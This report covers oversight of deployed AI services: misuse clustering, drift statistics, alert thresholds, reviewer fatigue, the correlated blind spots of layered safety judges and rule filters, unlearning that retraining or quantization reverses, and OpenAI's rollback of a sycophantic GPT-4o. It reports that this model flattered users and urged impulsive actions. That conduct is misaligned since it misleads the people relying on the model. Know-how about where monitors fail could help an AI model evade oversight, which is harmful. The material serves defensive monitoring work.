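On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to repeat it often.

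Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. Clio also grouped accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to produce explicit role-play. A search for matching phrases would have missed some of this abuse because the wording varied.

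The groups can also reveal weaknesses in other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate conversations for concern and compared its ratings with the flag rates of Anthropic's classifiers. Across groups, the ratings and flag rates had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In some groups where they disagreed, the classifiers were wrongly flagging advice on job applications or the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers also often missed translations of explicit material. Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct, so some of the apparent classifier errors could be the model's mistakes.

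Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can't do much about a single extreme case. Staff also have to interpret the groups of similar conversations it finds. A hundred similar questions about sedatives might come from one dealer or from a class of nursing students, and Anthropic does not ban accounts based only on a Clio group.

For general research, Clio has several privacy protections. The models leave personal details out of their summaries, the software discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any group whose summary still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that the layers could fail together, for instance if several models overlook the same kind of detail. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information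 from such summaries, describes the final check as a language model grading each summary from 1 to 5, which does not mathematically guarantee privacy.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts so that investigators know which ones to examine. The audit of the research version therefore doesn't show how much private information these staff can see.

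### Summarising one user's activity

Unlike Clio, which groups conversations from many users, the method that Sumers and colleagues describe usually examines one user at a time. A model first summarises each exchange, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report on what the user has been doing, with a harm rating and references to specific exchanges.

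A reviewer who finds the report worrying reads the exchanges it cites and a random sample of the user's other exchanges. The random sample matters because the model selected the citations, and they may be a few alarming exchanges from a mostly harmless history.

Anthropic staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the exchange was harmful. Reports on a user's overall activity were harder to score because they contain more inference. An attacker might try to mislead the summarising model, so Anthropic keeps the model's exact instructions secret.

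As of February 2025, the worst misuse of Claude's ability to use a computer that this monitoring had found was a limited amount of advertising spam, excluding activity by known testers. Models have become much more capable since then, so that result is little help in judging today's risk. The method should still be useful for agents, because their work often consists of hundreds of small steps that make sense only together.

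### Measuring drift

Drift calls for statistics on the whole system. One standard method is the cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, which adds up small departures from a baseline. For an increase, the formula is:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ₀ − *k*)

The running total on day *t* is *S*ₜ, which starts at zero. The day's measurement is *x*ₜ, the baseline average is μ₀, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, often set at half the increase the organisation wants to catch. The alarm goes off when *S*ₜ reaches the limit *h*.

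Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has 5,000 conversations a day, and customers ask for a human in 2% of them. The pharmacy wants to notice a rise to 2.4%, so it sets *k* at 0.2 percentage points and *h* at 1 point. If the rates over the next five days are 2.3%, 2.5%, 2.2%, 2.6% and 2.4%, the running total goes from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, and the alarm goes off on the fifth day. A 3% threshold on the daily rate would not have triggered an alarm.

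The alarm doesn't identify the cause. The assistant may have become worse, or a flu outbreak may have brought harder questions. Lowering *h*, like lowering a classifier's threshold, causes more false alarms and gives reviewers more work.

CUSUM follows one number at a time. To compare a whole set of categories with a baseline, analysts often use the population stability index, or PSI:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*)

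For each category, *q* is its share of outputs in the baseline, *p* is its current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed. Analysts customarily treat a value below 0.1 as a small change.

Suppose the pharmacy sorts the assistant's replies into three categories.

| Category | Baseline share (*q*) | Current share (*p*) | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
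| Complete answer | 90% | 85% | 0.0029 |
| Referral to a pharmacist | 9% | 12% | 0.0086 |
| Answer without a required warning | 1% | 3% | 0.0220 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0335 |

The index is about 0.033, well below 0.1, even though the rarest and most dangerous category, replies without a required warning, has tripled from 50 to 150 of the 5,000 replies sent each day. Chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 20. If the additional replies without a warning had replaced only complete answers, the index would not have reached 0.1 until the category made up about 6.3% of all replies.

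The pharmacy should therefore track missing warnings separately, perhaps with CUSUM, and use the index as a general check. The index also does not change if answers become less accurate but stay in the same categories. A kind of fault that was absent from the baseline has a *q* of zero, which makes the formula undefined. Analysts usually substitute a small number, so the index depends partly on the number they choose.

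Whatever statistic an organisation uses, how often it checks limits how soon it can find drift. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team used AI to extract clauses from contracts, and a quarterly check found that a vendor's software update had made the results worse. Checking quarterly could leave such a fault undiscovered for up to three months.

### An entry that never appeared

In another of COSO's cases, no output check could have caught the error because the system produced no output to check. A corporate accounting team used AI to estimate accruals from past invoices and record them. Accruals are expenses that belong to the current month but haven't been invoiced yet. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system didn't detect the change and stopped recording the monthly expense.

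The team found the omission in a month-end variance analysis, which compares actual figures with expected ones. This detective control worked because the expected figure did not depend on whether the AI system had produced an entry. A PSI calculated on entry types would probably have barely changed, since one missing accrual has little effect on a large set of accounts.

The late discovery delayed closing the month's books and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns, a review of the accrual rules at each month's close, and variance limits that trigger an immediate investigation when exceeded. COSO doesn't name the company or give the amount, so the case illustrates the method but can't show how often it succeeds.

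An organisation can look for missing outputs in other AI systems by comparing two independent counts. The pharmacy could compare the number of repeat prescriptions customers requested with the number its assistant sent to a pharmacist. If the assistant dropped some requests, the totals would differ even if every reply looked fine.

### What AI companies have found

Anthropic's misuse report, published in September 2026, covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Many were hard to recognise from a single exchange. In the table, "key" means a code that lets a customer's software use Claude.

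| Activity | Why one exchange could look ordinary | First lead | Known duration or scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance software for rockets in Yemen | Users split up the work and hid its purpose | Anthropic's own investigations | Users had already test-fired a rocket |
| Dating apps run largely by AI personas | The instructions resembled harmless role-play | Not reported | At least 25,000 people in two weeks |
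| Attacks on European political groups | The attacker used stolen keys, so the traffic mixed with the owners' | Not reported | One month |
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Stories resembled local journalism | Tip from investigators of the Wagner Group | Daily output, total duration not reported |
| Political posts in Kenya | Posts resembled citizens' comments | Tip from OpenAI | Several sessions |

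A blocked request can also provide a lead. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators followed up and found the platform for virologists that hid its content. Anthropic would have lost this lead if it had deleted the record of the request.

The report doesn't give an overall figure for how long detection took. The durations in the table are a rough guide at best, because an operation may have started before the period that Anthropic describes. Two useful measures would be the time from the first harmful exchange to the first alert and the time from that alert to the ban.

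Anthropic discovered some misuse too late to undo what Claude had helped build. A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not disable the platform, which runs on local machines with other models. The rocket developers in Yemen had also built simulation tools that work without Claude.

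Anthropic can sometimes act earlier against propaganda, because people may use Claude to plan a campaign before they publish anything. Anthropic says it stopped a French advertising company's network of about 70 fake news sites before the network gained a real audience. The sites had already published at least 8,913 articles by then, though Anthropic may have prevented them from deceiving many people.

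OpenAI has also found large operations by following small leads. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI inferred from those requests a much larger effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed research institute that published copied academic work.

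An AI company's log covers only part of such an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the groups behind these operations use several platforms and sometimes several AI models. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on a fake research centre in Latin America that Russians had set up with help from ChatGPT. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. Monitoring ChatGPT would not have found that work, so tips from other companies and outside investigators can be as important as better software.

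### What published cases leave out

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its report, not typical ones. The report is therefore good evidence that certain kinds of misuse occur and that Anthropic's monitoring can find them. Readers can't use it to estimate how common misuse is or to determine whether influence campaigns outnumber scams.

Nobody can calculate the monitoring's recall, because nobody knows how many operations it missed. The missed operations probably differ from those it caught. For example, people who write their employer's name in a prompt, as some of the Iranian propagandists did, are easier to identify than people who don't. The published cases may also make detection look faster than it is, because operations that Anthropic still hasn't found have no recorded delay.

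Precision is uncertain too, because Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts it investigated and cleared, or how many it banned by mistake. It searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This shows that a broad search can turn up a lot of innocent work, but it doesn't provide a false positive rate.

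Anthropic also reports that, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Those models have stricter safeguards, and Anthropic saw some users switch to weaker models after being blocked, so the safeguards probably partly explain this. But fewer people can use Mythos, and the most skilled attackers may have avoided detection. To separate these explanations, Anthropic could have testers run disguised misuse campaigns on each model and measure what share its monitors find and how quickly.

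## Setting alarm thresholds and planning human review

When harm is rare, even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 95 ÷ 595, or 16%.

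Bayes' rule gives the same result. If H means that an exchange is harmful and F that the classifier flags it, the probability of harm given a flag is:

P(H | F) = P(H) × P(F | H) / [P(H) × P(F | H) + P(not H) × P(F | not H)]

= 0.0001 × 0.95 / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.16

Recall stays at 95% throughout the table, and only the false positive rate changes. The last column is based on an assumed three minutes of review per flag.

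| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 95 | 50 | 66% | 7 hours |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% | 30 hours |
| 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 255 hours |

People who hear that a test is 99% accurate tend to forget how rare the thing it tests for is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The classic account for computer security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 but also flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than recall does.

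The same is true of the AI service, where perfect recall would raise the classifier's precision only from 16% to 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 28%. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing a classifier, because this one classifies 99.95% of exchanges correctly and one that never flagged anything would score higher, at about 99.99%.

Precision also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If an attack raised the number of harmful exchanges to 10,000 a day, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of 95%.

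### What each error costs

A false block harms the user immediately. The parent who asks the online pharmacy about paracetamol gets no answer, perhaps when they need it most. A false alert in a log doesn't affect the answer, but it takes up a reviewer's time and lets a stranger read the parent's conversation.

To choose a threshold, the team can compare these costs with the harm that a correct flag would avert. If *p* is the probability that an exchange is harmful, *B* is the harm that blocking it would avert, and *C* is the cost of a false block, blocking is worthwhile when:

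*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a false block costs $10 and a correct one averts $990 of harm, the software should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. For an alert in a log, the reviewer's time costs the same whether the alert is true or false, so the alert is worth reviewing if *p* > *C* / *B*, where *p* is the chance that it is true, *C* is the cost of review, and *B* is the harm that correction can still avert. At $20 an hour, three minutes of review costs $1. If correction would save $200, any alert with more than a 0.5% chance of being true is worth reviewing. If the harm is already complete and nobody can prevent a repeat, *B* is zero and the alert isn't worth reviewing.

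This rule works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 1% of the exchanges it scores at 0.01 are harmful. Many classifiers aren't calibrated. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a poorly calibrated model can rank attacks correctly on average and still score many of them below a cautious threshold.

A team without calibrated scores can measure both error rates at several thresholds and compare the total costs:

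daily cost = missed cases × *B* + false alarms × *C*

Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall from 95% to 99% and the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. The service would miss one harmful exchange a day instead of five, but would raise about 4,500 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than 4,500 ÷ 4 = 1,125 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true of help with a weapon, but probably isn't true of a rude reply. People can often agree on this ratio more easily than on how bad each error is in absolute terms.

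A team can also lower *C* by changing what happens after a flag. At Claude Code's false positive rate of 0.4%, if errors are independent, an agent that takes 500 checked actions has about an 87% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic notes that this is tolerable because after a false block the agent usually has to retry once rather than lose the whole session.

### From alerts to staff hours

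Reviewing 595 alerts at three minutes each takes about 30 hours. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful reading a day, the service needs five reviewers every day, and more to cover holidays. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it needs about 43 reviewers every day.

The three minutes is an assumption that each team should replace with its own measurement. In an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether an AI had copied the right figure from a table of a company's emissions. They took an average of 71 seconds for each of the first three tables and 48 seconds for each later one. At 48 seconds each, the 595 alerts would take only about eight hours, but an agent's session can be far longer than a table.

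A team that can't review every alert can rank them and work down the list until time runs out. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) tested this approach on eight collections of security alerts. Each alert was scored on its severity, how rare its type was, whether it recurred at regular intervals, and the number and variety of nearby alerts. Nearby alerts matter because a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be innocent, but all three on one machine in a day suggest an infection.

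The combined score ranked a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one about 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone. Most of the test environments were artificial, so the gain in a real company may differ. Uetz and colleagues assumed that every alert takes the same time to review, because they knew of no accepted way to estimate review time.

Ranking items by classifier score can help reviewers even where no threshold works well. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied a day of public Twitter posts from 2022, of which about 0.29% were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, mainly because the classifiers confused posts that were offensive but not hateful with hateful ones. But about half of the hateful posts were among the 3.2% with the highest scores.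 A reviewer reading only those would find hate in roughly one post in 22, compared with one in 345 across all posts.

If the AI service's staff have ten hours for review, they will read the top 200 of the 595 ranked alerts and leave two-thirds unread. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this share the uninvestigated rate and treats an excessive rate as one sign of alert fatigue. Staff could estimate how much harm they are missing by reading a small random sample of the unread alerts.

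### Adding a second layer

The service's classifier misses five harmful exchanges a day. Suppose the service adds a second classifier with a recall of 80%. If the two make independent errors, the second catches four of the five and one gets through. If the second misses every case that the first missed, all five get through:

independent errors: 100 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 missed

complete overlap: 100 × 0.05 = 5 missed

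The new layer may therefore raise overall recall by any amount from nothing up to the full increase to 99%, and the team can't tell how much from the layer's recall alone. The layer also adds false alarms. If it has the same false positive rate as the first and flags different harmless exchanges, the daily total of false alarms rises from 500 to 1,000.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on proposed agent actions, 560 of which a safeguard should have blocked. The safeguards were a set of 174 fixed rules that search for text patterns, and four language models acting as judges. Claude Opus and Claude Haiku each missed 59 of the 560 actions. They missed 29 of the same actions, compared with about six expected if their misses were independent. The fixed rules missed 75 actions, but only seven of those that Opus missed, close to the eight expected if their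 misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the layers' separate miss rates and *J* is the share of cases that both miss:

equivalent layers = ln *J* / ln √(*m*₁ × *m*₂)

Two layers with equal miss rates are worth 2 layers if their errors are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. Opus and Haiku together were worth 1.3 layers. Judges from different companies were worth little more, at most 1.6. The rules and a judge together were worth between 1.8 and 2.1.

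These figures don't prove that rules and judges fail independently, since some are based on only a handful of cases that both missed. Even independent failures wouldn't be enough, because the rules missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and other subjects they didn't cover. The figures also don't include attackers who adapted to the safeguards, and someone who knows the rules can write a command that avoids them.

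Improving one layer may also add nothing to the system as a whole. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught no action that had got past any group of three judges. A team should therefore test all its layers on the same harmful cases and count the cases that every layer misses.

Similar layers err together partly because models trained on similar data can learn the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, replacing both layers with better models will reduce the errors of each but make the second less useful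 as a check on the first.

Some cases are also hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from the same specification, but their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also reports a newer study of code written by twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Yang tried to separate shared difficulty from other causes and couldn't. Estimates of how much of the judges' excess overlap came from difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

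Changing the type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that both made many of the same errors when grading work. Combining them in a cascade brought only small gains.

Shared errors are hard to notice in deployment because layers that make the same mistake agree with each other. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) addresses this in tests by pairing each claim with its logical opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if every other model agrees with it.

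### What delay adds

Suppose the service keeps one classifier as a filter and checks its log for the five harmful exchanges that get through each day. All five come from the same fault, which staff can fix as soon as they find it. Even if the log check has perfect recall, five harmful exchanges will have occurred if staff find the fault after one day, and 35 if they find it after seven.

The difference is larger for continuing harm, such as leaked passwords. If five passwords leak each day at even intervals, their total exposure is 5 × *D*² / 2 password-days, where *D* is the delay in days. A one-day delay results in 2.5 password-days of exposure, and a seven-day delay results in 122.5, or 49 times as much.

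Having too few reviewers can delay the response to an alert, even if the alarm is fast. If the service raises 595 alerts a day and its staff can read 500, the backlog grows by 95 a day. After 30 days it contains 2,850 alerts, so if reviewers take the oldest first, even the most urgent new alert will wait nearly six days. COSO suggests tracking how long exceptions wait as well as how many there are.

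Ranking items for review can account for how quickly they cause harm. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers who acted shortly after posts appeared, in an order based on how hateful each post seemed and how much attention it drew in its first ten minutes. With the number of reviewers Twitter had reported, this prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful posts. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful posts in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. In reality, about 80% of the hateful posts were still online five months later, and Twitter was no more likely to remove popular ones than others.

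### Tired and trusting reviewers

The calculations so far apply only if reviewers recognise every true alarm. If they catch 80% of the 95, the service acts on 76 harmful exchanges a day and its real recall is 76%.

People who get too many false alarms tend to miss the real ones, a problem called alert fatigue. Axelsson, drawing on studies of power stations and factories, thought most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. In the example, 84% of alarms are false, so a reviewer who marked every alert "harmless" without reading it would be right 84% of the time. A manager who measures only reviewers' accuracy might not notice that the alerts were going unread.

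Requests for approval cause a similar problem. More recent figures from Anthropic show that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or change a file, but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. Users may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones, although they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. A tired person with no stake in the project may therefore catch very little that a classifier misses. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

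Reviewers can also trust an automated verdict too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Experience only partly protects human reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

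In an experiment by Beck and colleagues with 2,784 participants, people corrected the AI less often when they had to supply the right figure themselves. Those with favourable views of AI missed more of its mistakes, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. Reviewers of AI conversations may likewise miss harm that depends on the details of a policy.

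People don't always defer to automated systems, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of only 9.0% and 3.9% in its two samples. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive automated risk scores and finds no sign that they rely on the scores too much. The first randomised field trial found no effect on the main outcomes, which is reassuring about deference but may also mean that the scores made little difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A reviewer who clears 120 alerts a day is probably more prone to it than a judge who has to defend each decision.

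One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the classifier's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It takes longer, so a team might reserve it for the most serious cases. The team can also slip known harmful exchanges into the queue and measure how many each reviewer catches to estimate the missing recall directly.

### A reconciliation agent with a validated threshold

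In an example from COSO, an agent matches entries in a company's accounts. The agent posts a match automatically only if its confidence is above a threshold that the company has validated and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to decide.

A high score here means that the match looks safe, so raising the threshold sends more work to people. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 matches a day and posts the 9,700 that score above the threshold. At three minutes each, the remaining 300 take 15 hours to review. Lowering the threshold would shorten the queue, so it is tempting to lower it a little whenever staff fall behind. COSO lists this "threshold creep" as a risk. To prevent it, more than one person has to approve any change to the threshold, and the company records the change, checks a sample of matches afterwards and continues to monitor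 the agent's behaviour. COSO also recommends that the people who configure the agent not review its work.

A fault elsewhere can suddenly fill the review queue. In another of COSO's examples, a wrong currency conversion setting caused an AI system to flag many matches as exceptions at month-end, and the company closed its books two days late. The company then added an automatic check of exchange rates every morning, which removed the false alarms at their source without changing the threshold.

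Wrong matches that the agent posts with high confidence never enter the queue, so reviewers won't find them there. COSO therefore recommends that staff periodically redo some reconciliations by hand. If 0.1% of the 9,700 automatic postings are wrong, that is about ten errors a day, and a random sample of 100 postings has about a 10% chance of including at least one. The company would do better to combine the sample with an independent check, such as a bank reconciliation.

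## Correcting a fault and repairing the harm

Suppose the online pharmacy finds that its assistant now sends 150 replies a day without a required warning, up from 50. It has to fix the assistant and find the customers who may be about to take a medicine without knowing the risk. GAO counts both as corrective action, but an organisation can easily do one and forget the other. Unless the pharmacy contacts them, customers who received a faulty reply last week may still combine medicines that are dangerous together, even after the assistant is fixed. Until it is fixed, the pharmacy will have another 150 replies to follow up every day.

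### From alarm to closed case

Staff should first confirm that the anomaly is real, however it was detected. They read a sample of the replies, because the fault may be in the software that counts missing warnings. They then grade the problem by how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is continuing. For example, a missing reminder to take a tablet with food can wait until morning, but a missing warning about two products that both contain paracetamol needs immediate attention.

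The next step is to contain the problem, even if nobody knows the cause yet. The pharmacy could send every question about doses to a human pharmacist. Customers would wait longer, but most would probably accept that for a day or two.

Any change to the system can destroy evidence, so staff should first save the standing instructions, settings, model version and affected conversations. If the harm is too urgent to wait, they should save these during containment. If the pharmacy normally deletes its logs after 30 days, it should suspend deletion of these records.

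To find the cause, staff compare the date the rise began with a list of recent changes, try to reproduce the fault, and undo the changes one at a time. COSO lists common causes of faults in generative AI, including wrong settings, faulty retrieval, badly designed prompts, poor data, unapproved model changes and vendor updates. If the pharmacy added an instruction to keep replies short on the day the rise began, and removing it brings the warnings back in test conversations, that instruction is probably the cause.

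The repair is then to delete the line or reword it to exempt warnings. Staff test the new version on the conversations that failed and some ordinary ones, since a repair can break something else.

The pharmacy can use the log to identify the customers it needs to help. If the fault lasted a week, 1,050 replies lacked a warning. About 350 of them would have lacked one even without the fault, but the customers who received them need the warning too. Pharmacists should start with the customers who asked about the most dangerous medicines.

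The pharmacy may also have to notify staff, the model's vendor or a regulator. COSO advises organisations to decide in advance who must hear about an incident and how quickly. If customers are still in danger, the pharmacy should warn them during containment and not wait for the repair.

The last step is to record the correction. GAO suggests that the record include the root cause, the planned actions, milestones, completion dates, a measure of progress and the name of the responsible official. The measure of progress keeps staff from closing the case as soon as an engineer installs the fix. For example, the pharmacy might require missing warnings to stay at or below 50 a day for two weeks, and it could also review why it had tolerated 50. COSO also recommends a playbook that matches common failures with remedies agreed in advance, so that staff would not have to debate whether to switch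 the assistant off during a failure.

### Comparing the remedies

The speeds below are rough estimates and leave out the time needed to find the cause.

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Main side effect | Undoes harm already done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed threshold | Minutes | Everything the classifier checks | More false alarms or more missed cases | No |
| Changed system prompt | Minutes to hours | Every conversation that uses the prompt | Unexpected changes in other behaviour | No |
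| Withdrawn tool permission | Minutes | Every action through that tool | Stops legitimate work too | No |
| Account suspension | Minutes | One account | May lock out an innocent user | No |
| Retrained classifier | Days to weeks | The categories it covers | New errors | No |
| Rollback | Minutes to a day or more | Everything the update changed | Removes the update's improvements | No |
| Retrained model | Weeks to months | The model's general behaviour | New faults elsewhere | No |
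| Machine unlearning | Days to weeks | Particular knowledge in the model | Damage to related knowledge | Only if the harm is that the model holds the information |
| Restored backup, refund or correction | Minutes to weeks | Known victims | Errors in deciding what to restore or whom to pay | Yes, at least partly |

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the software gives the model in every conversation. Changing it, like most of the other remedies, only prevents the fault from recurring. Even a rollback, which returns the software to an earlier state, does nothing for the people already harmed.

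In COSO's contract review case, a legal team used a tool to find clauses that let a party end a contract without giving a reason. The team rolled back a faulty vendor update within 24 hours of discovering the problem, but by then the update could have been in use for months. Any clauses the tool missed in that time would remain undetected until someone read the contracts again. The team required reviewers to confirm each extraction before a legal decision, but a reviewer checking the extracted clauses may not notice that one is missing.

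A team can use a quick remedy to contain a fault while it prepares a slower one. It can also decide in advance what will trigger a remedy. In another of COSO's examples, a company retrains the model that monitors its expenses whenever monthly precision or recall falls below a set limit. People then compare the new and old versions side by side, and both the control's owner and its reviewers must approve the new one before it is deployed.

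### Whether unlearning lasts

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned something, such as a patient's medical record or a method for making a weapon. If *A* is the training process, *D* the training data and *F* the part to forget, the ideal result is:

unlearned model ≈ *A*(*D* without *F*)

The surest way to remove *F* from a model is to delete it from the training data and train again, which is very expensive for a large model. Most methods instead adjust the existing weights until the model stops answering questions about *F* but still does well on other subjects. This is weaker evidence of removal, because a model can fail to produce a fact that its weights still contain.

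In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and asked about the others, which nobody could guess from the retrained ones. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so the methods had mostly hidden the information.

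Unlearning can also fail without an attacker. Operators often compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits, a process called quantization. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision, but 83% after compression to four bits per weight. These figures are for unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the kind of method a company would want to use.

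Newer unlearning methods may last longer, but these results are a good reason to repeat the test after retraining or compression. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because anyone with the files can retrain or compress them. A company that keeps its weights private has more control over them, so even imperfect unlearning may be useful as an extra safeguard.

### OpenAI's rollback of a flattering model

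In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

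The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

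Before release, OpenAI's standard behaviour evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

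The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. Flattery that won approval in training could also win it in the test. The expert testers used a different kind of evidence, so their doubts were more valuable than their small number might suggest.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The fault therefore lasted about five days, from the start of the release to the end of the rollback.

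OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected its effects to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

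Nearly all of this corrects the process. OpenAI's account describes no attempt to help people who had already acted on the model's advice. Identifying them would have been hard, but OpenAI could, for example, have put a notice in the affected conversations.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic had a harder fault to diagnose in the summer of 2025, when the quality of Claude's answers declined. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's report, traces the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

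| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Corrected on September 4, and on most platforms by September 16 |
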